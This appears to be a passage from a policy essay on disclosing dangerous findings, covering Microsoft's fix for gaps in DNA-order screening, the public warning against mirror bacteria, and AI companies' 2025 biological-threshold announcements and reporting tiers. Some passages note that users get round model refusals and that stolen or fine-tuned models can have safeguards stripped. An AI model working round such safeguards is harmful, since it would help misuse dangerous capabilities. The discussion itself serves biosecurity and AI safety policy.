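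Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security executives and assembled a response team like those that handle serious software flaws. It included people from Twist and IDT, which compete to sell DNA, and from BBN, Battelle and Aclid, which make screening software.

Beal asked early on whom the team could safely tell. They decided they could include anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because such a person was already close enough to the problem. This applies Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of counterfactual possession to individuals, who in this case could also help with the repair.

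The companies changed their own tools while Horvitz and Wittmann played the attacker and sent them new variants to classify. This meant that outsiders tested competing products on the same variants. The team's 2026 follow-up numbered the providers instead of naming them, so that readers could see how well screening worked without getting a ranking of companies.

Wittmann recalled that all the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two, although the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, counted updates to three of the four tools. The wider testing took much longer. The team worked confidentially with its partners for ten months in all, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

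Around July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, through which more than 40 companies and organisations in 10 countries agree on screening practices. Its members learned about the flaw, the details of the fix and where to get the updated software at the same time. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the consortium, said that members were grateful and found it comforting that a solution already existed. He was also one of the researchers, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account is plausible because a company that learns of a weakness and its fix together has little reason to panic and knows what to do next.

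The wait meant that, for most of a year, a supplier outside the group could not have known to look for the problem. A supplier using one of the updated tools might have received the protection without being told why, while one using a different tool went on accepting orders with the gap open. The team accepted this risk because a wider warning before a fix was ready might have reached somebody who wanted to exploit the gap.

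### What the team published and what it kept back

The public first saw the work in a preprint in December 2024, about five months after the consortium did. The paper in *Science* followed ten months later. Wittmann said the team wrote the paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent one and a half to two years working out what it should contain and how to release it.

The experts the team consulted gave contradictory advice. Some thought nobody should ever share this kind of information because misuse could be catastrophic, while others thought nobody could build defences without it. The team's first submission to *Science* left out so much that the journal rejected it as too vague to reproduce. The team then built the kind of managed-access system that the H5N1 advisory board had lacked.

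They began by asking what harm someone might do with each piece of information, and whether publishing it would make that easier than it already was. The design software was free, so much of what they had removed from the preprint turned out to be safe enough to restore. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, one of the authors, described three kinds of material that they still held back:

- The variant sequences, which would save someone the work of generating them.
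- The sequences together with a record of which ones the tools had flagged. The authors thought this would help a bad actor rather more.
- The complete software, which other scientists might need to reproduce the study or build better screening.

Researchers who want any of this material apply to IBBIS with their name, affiliation and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian said that people with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking should find it fairly easy to get access. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them.

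Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement in perpetuity, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. IBBIS can release material if the risk subsides. As far as Microsoft knows, this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard.

The extra detail seems to have made the warning more persuasive. Alexanian said the work excited scientists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design, because earlier papers on AI and biosecurity had contained so little data. An AI developer that tells its rivals only that a threshold was crossed may meet the same scepticism as those earlier papers.

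Managed access still depends on trust, because a committee can confirm that an applicant works at a university but cannot see what they do with the files.

### The software model and its measured effects

The team borrowed its approach from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual practice in software security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. If several companies' products have the same flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can warn them all together. The finder normally sets a deadline. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days and then publishes even if there is no fix.

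The threat of publication matters because companies fix flaws faster when the public knows about them. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues found that, at any given moment, a company that had not yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. If those chances stayed constant over time, a patch that would take an average of 100 days while the flaw was private would take about 40 days after disclosure. In a related study, Arora and other colleagues found that companies also fixed a flaw sooner when more of their rivals had it.

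Attackers also read disclosures. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records of files downloaded to 11 million computers and found 18 software flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, so secrecy had not protected the victims. But after disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Because attackers already knew about every flaw in this sample, the figures don't show how often disclosure alerts attackers to a flaw that none of them had found.

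A rough calculation combines the two results. Suppose a flaw attracts the same number of attacks every day until the patch arrives. Publishing immediately cuts the wait for a patch from 100 days to 40, which lowers the total number of attacks only if publicity multiplies the daily number by less than 2.5. Much of Bilge and Dumitraş's range is far above that. A private warning with a deadline is meant to get some of the speed without the extra attacks.

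Newer evidence suggests that defenders have less time even after a patch exists. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, studied flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch came out. On average, the attacks began 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019, and five days after it in 2023. A patch can reveal the flaw because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, much as the Soviet translators could compare two editions of the Smyth report.

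A DNA supplier runs the screening software on its own orders, so a fix takes effect as soon as the supplier updates, whereas a software company has to wait for its customers to install a patch. Microsoft also departed from usual practice by delaying publication until the fixes were in place and widely adopted, and it has not described a fixed deadline. That worked with partners who wanted to solve the problem, but a company that preferred to do nothing could have used an open-ended promise not to publish to put off the work indefinitely.

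### Where the analogy fails

A software flaw usually has an owner who can remove it. In the DNA case, the owners of the screening tools could fix their tools, but nobody could withdraw the design software, which was already free to download. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, add that weaknesses in screening tools also differ from ordinary software flaws in that they tend to appear in many tools at once, because they arise from changes in biological knowledge and from problems in public databases. One discovery can therefore expose much of the industry. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which maintains a shared definition of the sequences that tools should catch, has already had to coordinate responses to more than one study. It has drawn up data-sharing agreements and is trying to set up a permanent working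 group.

A fix also protects only against orders that companies screen. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* described most DNA screening as voluntary and uneven. A bill before the US Senate, S. 3741, would make screening mandatory and add enforcement. Until such a law passes, a customer turned away by one company can look for another that screens poorly or not at all.

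This fix may not last. Wittmann and colleagues later gave the four tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. But the researchers expect the current screening method to fail if design software becomes much more capable, and no replacement is ready. An outside expert told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, that predicting which newly created proteins might be dangerous would be a significant challenge. Diggans would like the exercise repeated every six months, because the design tools in the original study were already two years old when the paper appeared.

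This is harder when the finding concerns what an AI model can do. The model's developer can train it to refuse certain requests, filter its answers or limit who may use it. These measures restrict the capability without removing it, and users sometimes get round them. If the developer has released the model's weights publicly, it can't update the copies people have already downloaded. A rival's model needs its own safeguards, which only the rival can add.

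Sometimes the defence lies outside the model, and a biological weakness may have no patch. Wittmann argues for safeguards across the whole system because software that designs useful proteins can also design harmful ones, and it is often impossible to tell them apart from the output. Checks on customers and DNA orders would help even if a model's developer had never received the warning.

The recipients' motives also differ. A DNA supplier that learns its filter misses toxins has little use for that information beyond urgently fixing the filter, whereas an AI company might also use a rival's finding to guide its own research. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have nevertheless agreed to share some findings of this kind with one another.

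They also have no obvious date for ending secrecy. In software, a finder can publish when the patch is ready or the 90 days run out. A developer with a dangerous-capability finding might wait until its rivals have tested their models and added safeguards, but it may be unable to confirm that they have. It could instead wait until rivals would have reached the capability anyway, but the warning may then come too late to affect models they have already released.

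## The public warning about mirror bacteria

Microsoft's team told most DNA suppliers about the gap in their screening only once a fix was ready. In December 2024, another group of scientists publicly warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody can yet make these bacteria, and there is no adequate defence against them. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argued that nobody should make them. Some of the paper's 38 authors had spent years working towards such cells.

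### What mirror life is and why it could be dangerous

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each of these molecules. Scientists would have to build one, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse every molecule at once.

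A mirror bacterium would work as well on its own as the ordinary one it copied, but its interactions with other organisms could be dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and reversed molecules would fit immune receptors poorly, like a left hand in a right-handed glove. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy body clears them. Adamala and colleagues feared that people, animals and plants would often fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply and kill their hosts.

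Viruses and predators such as amoebae keep ordinary bacteria in check outside the body. Mirror bacteria would resist those viruses and probably many of the predators. The authors could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

The evidence for this is indirect. Experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies, but nobody has tested a whole mirror microbe because none exists. The *Science* article therefore repeatedly uses "could" and "might". Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who co-chaired the group, was more confident in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), where he predicted that the organisms would escape immune detection completely or almost completely.

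Scientists could try to make mirror bacteria dependent on a substance found only in laboratories, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it. Once a contained version existed, someone else could also remove the safeguard fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

### How would-be builders came to oppose the idea

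Mirror life had previously attracted a lot of enthusiasm. In their book *Regenesis*, Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church proposed that mirror life could be a self-contained system for experiments because it would not affect other life, as *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts. In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days thinking up daring research for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria were one of their strongest candidates, according to Stephen Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. That year the foundation awarded $3 million to a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

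Also in 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab. Ornes reports that someone in its biosecurity group had suggested looking into mirror life, and Esvelt started reading to see whether it was worth worrying about.

Esvelt later signed the warning alongside recipients of the $3 million grant. The other authors included immunologists, ecologists and biosecurity experts, and the group worked in seven countries, including China, India and the United States. Most of them at first doubted that mirror bacteria posed a major risk. They kept their manuscript confidential while they prepared it, so the people with the most reason to defend the research examined the argument before the public did. Two biochemists who had hoped to help create mirror life, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, changed their minds and became authors. The best-documented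 changes of plan came from this private discussion of the evidence, before the public warning.

### Why the authors chose a public warning

The group could have warned only the few laboratories and funders already involved. Its almost 300-page *Technical report on mirror bacteria*, which accompanied the *Science* article, acknowledged that publishing would create an attention hazard and that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best way to reduce it. The group gave two reasons for warning the public anyway.

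One reason for warning the public was that well-meaning scientists would probably create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody objected. Many academics wanted to, and several funders had supported them. Researchers unaware of the danger might even make the organisms hardier, for example to make them easier to grow in a laboratory. A private warning would have reached the people known to be interested in 2024, but not those who took up the idea over the next two decades or the many others developing the underlying techniques.

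The other reason concerned people who might want to cause harm. The authors estimated that creating mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised supplies. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. A reckless group would struggle to do this alone, but it might benefit from work that respectable scientists had published or funders had paid for. The warning was meant to cut off that help, which did not require persuading the reckless group itself.

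The authors judged that publication gave such a group very little it could use in the near term. Their published rationale was based on how hard the work still was, and did not mention withholding any details. Keeping quiet would also have hidden little, because *Regenesis* and the 2019 grant had already made the goal public. As a reader pointed out online, the economist Robin Hanson had raised the danger 14 years before the report.

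Jason Crawford gives another argument for openness in *Biological risk from the mirror world*, writing that the threat is avoidable only if people have common knowledge of it. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. A funder who has it can turn down a proposal without worrying that another funder will approve it in ignorance. Private letters to each funder would not create common knowledge unless the recipients learned that the others had been told.

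The warning had many authors, which offers some protection against the unilateralist's curse. But they all chose to sign it, so their agreement does not show how many informed people would have preferred silence.

### What happened next

In February 2025, scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the *Science* authors wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped, and that they knew of no scientist who still had that long-term goal.

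This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Only a few scientists had been pursuing the goal, none of them was close, and the authors' count would miss a secret project. Some interest also remains. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan "toward mirror life synthesis", describes a talk in which the speaker estimated the economic benefits and argued that making mirror life would greatly speed up work on new drugs and materials. Other speakers covered the ecological risks and international biosecurity, so the warning had at least changed what the meeting discussed.

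Open Philanthropy, the Sloan, Packard and Moore foundations, and the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison paid for a new body, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to coordinate further work on the risks. Conferences were planned for Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and the US National Academies took on an independent study. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommended putting international guardrails in place well before anyone can create a mirror organism.

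The firmest official measure so far is the July 2026 American policy that bans federal funding for experiments like Fouchier's. Wain-Hobson points to a footnote that includes the creation of mirror organisms in the prohibited work, which the American government had been funding seven years earlier. The ban applies to federally funded research at home and abroad, and violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Officials would probably not have singled out mirror organisms without the 2024 warning.

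No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it now. Much of the difficulty is deciding where a ban should begin. Adamala and colleagues wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of certain mirror materials. But they opposed new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting medicines, and on most research into synthetic cells. Szostak argues in *The story of mirror life* (2025) that progress in those two fields will eventually converge and make a mirror cell possible.

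The authors also recommended preparing for failure by developing detection methods, as long as nobody built mirror bacteria in the process. Some of this work has begun. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes an optical test, and in November Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect such organisms.

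### Objections to the warning

Some scientists think the danger is overstated. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the biologist Andrew Ellington argued that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with existing life, and he questioned raising the alarm so early. Much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat has the wrong handedness for a mirror microbe. The scientists who issued the warning agree that this would be a handicap, but they think mirror bacteria could find enough usable food, including inside plants and animals, and that having few predators could outweigh the disadvantage.

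Nobody can settle this directly without making the organism. Researchers can still test parts of the argument safely, for instance by studying how immune systems respond to separate mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues argue that, until such work provides reassurance, the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to build the bacteria. That seems right for a harm that might be irreversible, particularly when the expected benefits are small. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, reached a similar view using a framework they had developed for dangerous pathogen research. They considered mirror molecules worth pursuing but found that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits.

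*The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* objects that the debate has concentrated on the dangers and neglected the exciting opportunities the bacteria would bring. *Synthetic Mirror Bacteria as a Frontier for Chiral Synthetic Biology and Biocontainment* repeats the older hope that reversed chemistry would help isolate the organisms from natural life, but concedes that this would not remove the ecological risks. The scientists who issued the warning reply that laboratories can make the useful molecules in other ways. They also consider the lack of interaction with natural life part of the problem, because natural defences depend on that interaction.

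The publicity may itself have been dangerous. Church, who signed the warning, told Harvard Magazine that someone "sufficiently mischievous could start with what we've already published and run with it", as quoted in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. This is hard to reconcile with the technical report's account of the barriers, although starting such a project is much easier than finishing it. The two writers in Think Global Health thought that hardly anyone would want a weapon that harmed everybody, but they worried about an extremist group trying to do as much damage as possible. Al-Zawahiri's message suggests that such groups do pay attention to what their enemies fear.

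The paper's answer to this worry is strongest for the next ten years. After that, the technology will be cheaper and better understood, and nobody will be able to withdraw the idea. Publication was therefore a gamble that scientists and governments would put controls in place before then. If they do not, the warning could end up advertising the danger.

### Why restraint was plausible

The case for a public warning about mirror bacteria was strong, even though a warning can save a rival that is far behind years of work. The idea was already public and the remaining obstacles were technical, so the warning saved anyone trying to make them little time. The case was also strong because nobody can use mirror bacteria until somebody has made them.

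The scientists who had to hold back also gave up very little and, unlike the developers in the race models, had hardly any prize to win. They could still study mirror molecules, and no company had a product to lose. No government had an obvious military reason to create the bacteria first, since they could kill its own population and destroy its crops.

These conditions may not last. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the authors, told Noema that he could imagine a future drug company promising to build mirror life and keep it safely contained. The field was also so small in 2024 that a few dozen people included many of its leading figures, and reaching everyone will be harder once more laboratories have the necessary skills. The authors therefore wanted controls on materials and funding as well as promises from scientists.

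Frontier AI developers meet few of these conditions. The closest similarity is that training a leading model, for now, takes a great deal of money and specialised equipment. But skill at biology or hacking tends to improve along with the general abilities that companies sell, so a company cannot simply leave out the dangerous part. Governments also have military uses for cyber capabilities, and a rival may be only months behind. A warning is therefore more likely to persuade an AI company to add safeguards than to abandon a model. An AI company that doubts a warning does have an advantage over the biologists because it can test its own model, whereas nobody can fully test the claims about mirror bacteria without creating the bacteria.

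## Biological thresholds announced by AI companies since 2025

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each announced that a new AI model might have reached a biological threshold or come close to one. All three companies released their models with added safeguards and published their reasons, so every competitor could read the warnings.

### The announcements of 2025

Anthropic made the first of these announcements on 22 May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). The company's policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*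 (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. It could no longer rule this out, however, because the model had clearly beaten its predecessor on substitute tasks and some outside testers had found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. A sister model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less and did not come near the threshold.

On 18 June, OpenAI forecast that upcoming models would reach High in biology. It promised not to release such a model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. This was the first model OpenAI had classified as High, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could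 meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It chose the classification because the agent was a small improvement over earlier models that were already "on the cusp". OpenAI gave the same explanation, in nearly the same words, when it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High soon afterwards.

Google sets an alert threshold below each of its critical capability levels so that it has time to respond before a model reaches that level. On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind announced in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for the level at which a model could significantly help someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. The company added safeguards while it investigated further.

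Google later decided that Deep Think had not reached the level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, put the newer Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold. The company had revised its framework in September to focus more on the harm a model would probably add in the real world and less on capability alone. The result therefore does not show that Gemini 3 Pro had less knowledge of biology than Deep Think, and it did better on some laboratory questions.

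### The position in 2026

OpenAI's High classification in biology applied to a single new product in July 2025 and has since become routine at the company. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes advanced biological capabilities as improving rapidly and becoming more widely available. In August, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and treated both as High in biology and chemistry. The update gave even free users a new default model.

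The Irish Times reported in September that Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer for those subjects. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told the newspaper that there was no scientific consensus yet on how large the danger is, though he thought that scientists and policymakers were unprepared.

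Competitors now learn very little from another High classification. They would learn more from an announcement that a model could help experts design new biological threats, because fewer people assume that models have that capability. OpenAI had outside specialists test ChatGPT agent for this capability, and they found that the model could summarise the published literature well but gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

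### What such short gaps imply

| Date in 2025 | Announcement | Days after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Anthropic cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 needs ASL-3 | 0 |
| 18 June | OpenAI expects upcoming models to reach High | 27 |
| 17 July | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High | 56 |
| 1 August | Google reports an early alert for Deep Think | 71 |

The gaps between these announcements may differ from the gaps between the models' capabilities, because the companies define their thresholds differently and test mainly when they have something to release. OpenAI's earlier models were already close to its threshold, so OpenAI may not have been behind Anthropic.

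The dates suggest that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could not have sped each other up much by revealing that such capabilities were feasible. If OpenAI had learned everything it needed from Anthropic's announcement, it would have gained at most eight weeks. The warning probably did little to change OpenAI's precautions either, because the company was already running biological tests during training and had put early versions of its safeguards into models below the High threshold. OpenAI based its decision on improvements in its own models and Google based its decision on its own tests, so parallel progress explains the sequence of announcements better than influence does.

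A warning can be more useful to a developer that is not testing its models. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (March 2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues found that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had published almost nothing about the safety testing of their models. They may have run tests without publishing them. If they had not, Anthropic's announcement gave them a reason to start, and it gave them more new information than it gave OpenAI.

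Short gaps also leave little time to confirm a finding. In February 2026, Active Site published a laboratory trial with novices, which is the most direct evidence so far on whether models of that generation could help beginners. The trial appeared about nine months after Anthropic's announcement and long after OpenAI and Google had released their models. A developer that waits for evidence of this quality before warning its competitors will usually be too late.

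### How much a competitor could learn

An announcement that a company cannot rule out a capability is weak evidence that the capability exists. As an invented example, suppose a competitor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that current models can give novices serious help, and that a company is twice as likely to make such an announcement if the models can do this as if they cannot. One announcement would raise the competitor's estimate to 46 per cent, and three independent ones would raise it to 77 per cent.

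The three companies' findings were not fully independent. OpenAI and Google both used tests from SecureBio, and Anthropic consulted the same organisation about how attacks might happen. A shared mistake about which skills matter could have misled all three, so a careful competitor should have treated their announcements as weaker evidence than three independent findings.

Anthropic and Google both withheld their threat models, meaning the attacks they were worried about and the steps where a model might help. Anthropic's reason was that publishing them might encourage people to try the attacks. It disclosed much more about its safeguards. To build the filters that monitor Opus 4's conversations, the company divided uses of the model into forbidden, acceptable but sensitive, and harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained separate models to block the forbidden kind.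 Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because a model's files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives the company a better chance of noticing.

Anthropic hoped these details would help other companies that were adding similar protections. A competitor that read the report therefore learned more about protecting a model than about making one dangerous. That is a good balance for a warning, and a developer writing privately to a competitor could copy it.

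OpenAI published more about the finding itself. Its system card described an assessment in which eight SecureBio staff tested a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. The agent was about as good as an earlier model, o3, except on tasks that involved finding and combining many sources. On ten very difficult questions of that kind, chosen because o3 usually got them wrong, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 difficult virology questions that o3 also tended to fail, the agent did no better than o3.

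A competitor could learn from this to test its model with web access and other tools, because the model alone may look safer than the finished product. The same result shows how to make a model more useful for biology, although any company building an agent would have given it web access anyway. The comparison with o3 may have mattered more. *ChatGPT Agent*, a summary by the outside analyst ailabwatch, reports that the agent and o3 performed similarly on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. A competitor whose existing model was as good as o3 had reason to think that its model might be near the threshold too.

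Press coverage presented the finding as more certain than OpenAI had. A day after the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that the High classification meant the model could give novices meaningful assistance and enable them to create known biological or chemical threats. That is the definition of the threshold, but OpenAI had written that it lacked definitive evidence that the agent met it. A competing laboratory would probably check the system card, but a less expert reader might see only the news report.

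### What the novice trial found

Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI help. Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. If the groups were split as evenly as possible, with 77 people using AI and 76 not, the success rates were 5.2 and 6.6 per cent respectively.

A rough 95 per cent confidence interval from these numbers runs from about a fifth of the internet-only success rate to nearly three times that rate. The trial is therefore consistent with AI seriously hindering participants, making no difference or helping them greatly. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

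Other evidence suggests that knowledge on paper did not translate easily into laboratory success. In OpenAI's tests, even the older GPT-4o beat the average human score on questions about virology experiments. But seven experts who each spent three to five hours with ChatGPT agent found that it still got some details wrong, which could set a moderately experienced person back by months. They thought the real danger was a resourceful novice who kept trying. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for people with technical training but gave little help to those with less, and sometimes hindered them.

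Google DeepMind had considered preliminary results from what was probably the same trial when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. Panoplia Laboratories ran that trial, and the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded it. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was older than the model Google was about to release. Laboratory trials often have this problem because they take so long that developers have usually moved on to better models by the time the results arrive. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told The Irish Times that detecting a jump in biological ability would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments", whereas a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect.

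### What a premature warning costs

Google's reversal shows that an early warning can be false, though the trial does not prove that the companies were wrong to take precautions. The downsides of adding safeguards too soon are best considered separately from the downsides of announcing a finding too soon.

Unnecessary safeguards mainly add expense and inconvenience. Anthropic's filters require additional computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, so the company set up a way for vetted organisations to get exemptions. These drawbacks are reversible, and Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Acting early also gave the company time to find faults in the safeguards before a more dangerous model needed them. For similar reasons, *Risky Business*, published by NTI, an American non-profit that works on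 biosecurity, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

A premature announcement is harder to undo. Google took three months to report that Deep Think had not reached the level, and it did so in a technical document about a different model. Anyone who had read only the first announcement would still think the question was open. Someone looking for a weapon could take an interest in AI because of a capability it does not have, much as al-Zawahiri became interested in biological weapons when he heard that they were simple to make. Competitors may also spend money looking for that capability, or take the next warning less seriously.

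A company will have trouble adding safeguards without revealing the finding that prompted them. Its public policy explains which protections each threshold requires, and users notice when a model starts refusing biology questions, so competitors can infer the finding. The company can still reduce the harm from a false alarm by describing its uncertainty, as all three companies did, and by sending any correction to the same people who received the warning.

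Waiting also has a downside, which may be much greater. If a competitor releases a model without safeguards because nobody warned it, people may already have misused that model by the time better evidence arrives. This is a stronger reason for an early private warning to a competitor about to release a similar model than for an early public announcement.

### The industry's reporting tiers

Two months before Anthropic's announcement, the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum had worked out preliminary guidance on what to publish. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information from biological tests by who should see it.

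| Readers | What they may see | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, main results and limitations | Outsiders can judge and build on the work at little risk |
| Trusted networks, including governments, researchers and other AI developers | Detailed threat models, full methods, detailed analysis and elicitation techniques | Specialists need these to improve their tests, but they could show an attacker what to try |
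| The model's developer and others responsible for its safety, including some government agencies | Exploitable weaknesses in a particular model, data used to improve its biology and private test sets | The risk of wider sharing outweighs the benefit |

The trusted group includes competing developers, so the companies did not think commercial rivalry alone was a reason to withhold detailed results from a developer. Detailed models of very severe threats are an exception and should stay mostly private, even from trusted readers. A weakness in a model can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months. But when competitors are only weeks apart, another company with the same weakness might release several models in those 12 months before learning about it.

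The experts disagreed most about elicitation. Many wanted to publish the techniques so others could reproduce the results, but too few agreed to put them in the public tier. The guidance suggests publishing only how many hours the testers spent or general principles, such as the use of tools. A competitor could then judge whether its own testers had tried hard enough, but would not learn the techniques.

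How much a company should publish also depends on what it finds. If tests suggest that a model lacks a dangerous capability, some experts want the company to disclose more, so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, the company may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This makes sense for any single report, but a sudden switch from detailed results to only a risk level could reveal the finding, like the silence that Flerov noticed. OpenAI avoided this problem by publishing a long account of ChatGPT agent, perhaps because its finding was precautionary and it had less to hide.

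*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a proposal by government testers at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, also separates the public, trusted organisations and the model's developer. It recommends as much openness as possible by default, with withholding as a deliberate exception, whereas the companies want to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that it is safe. The difference matters most for uncertain findings, which a company would need a reason to withhold under the Canadian approach.

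### Whether to publish results from before safeguards

A developer can test a model before adding safeguards, to find out what the model is able to do, or afterwards, to see what users can get from it. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report both results. A model that refuses every dangerous request may look safe, but users can sometimes get round the refusals, customers may be able to remove them with further training, and a thief could copy the model and strip them out. The earlier tests give an idea of how bad that would be, and the later ones show whether the company's protections work, which will matter more as its models improve.

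To illustrate this, Bowen and colleagues compared four models. They estimated each model's chemistry knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice questions, which were mild enough that the models seldom refused, and then measured how often it answered 39 openly dangerous questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o answered about half of the dangerous questions, while o1 answered 10 to 15 per cent. Anyone who saw only the multiple-choice scores would have thought the two were equally risky. The researchers did not present these results as definitive safety ratings, and the models are now old, but the example supports their main point.

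One objection is that a company needs only one good argument that its model is safe. If the model can't do anything dangerous, it hardly matters whether it refuses harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues reply that the company's next model may be more capable, and it would be better to discover weak safeguards before then. Another objection is that testing may require a company to create a version of its model that never refuses, which someone could steal. Bowen and colleagues accept that this risk is real but think strict security can control it.

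Test results from before safeguards are added are more useful to a competitor than results from after. Its own model will have different safeguards, so it needs to know how much a model of roughly that ability can do without any. Results without safeguards are also stronger evidence that a dangerous capability is feasible, because a high score reveals far more about the underlying capability than a report that a finished product refuses nearly all dangerous requests.

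Bowen and colleagues want companies, at a minimum, to state publicly whether a model has crossed a threshold and to give the detailed methods and results to government institutes, which would write public summaries. They do not want companies to publish everything. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance comes close to this proposal, because it also allows companies to publish general risk levels from before and after safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI published results for ChatGPT agent without its refusals, and Google noted that it had tested Deep Think without the new protections.

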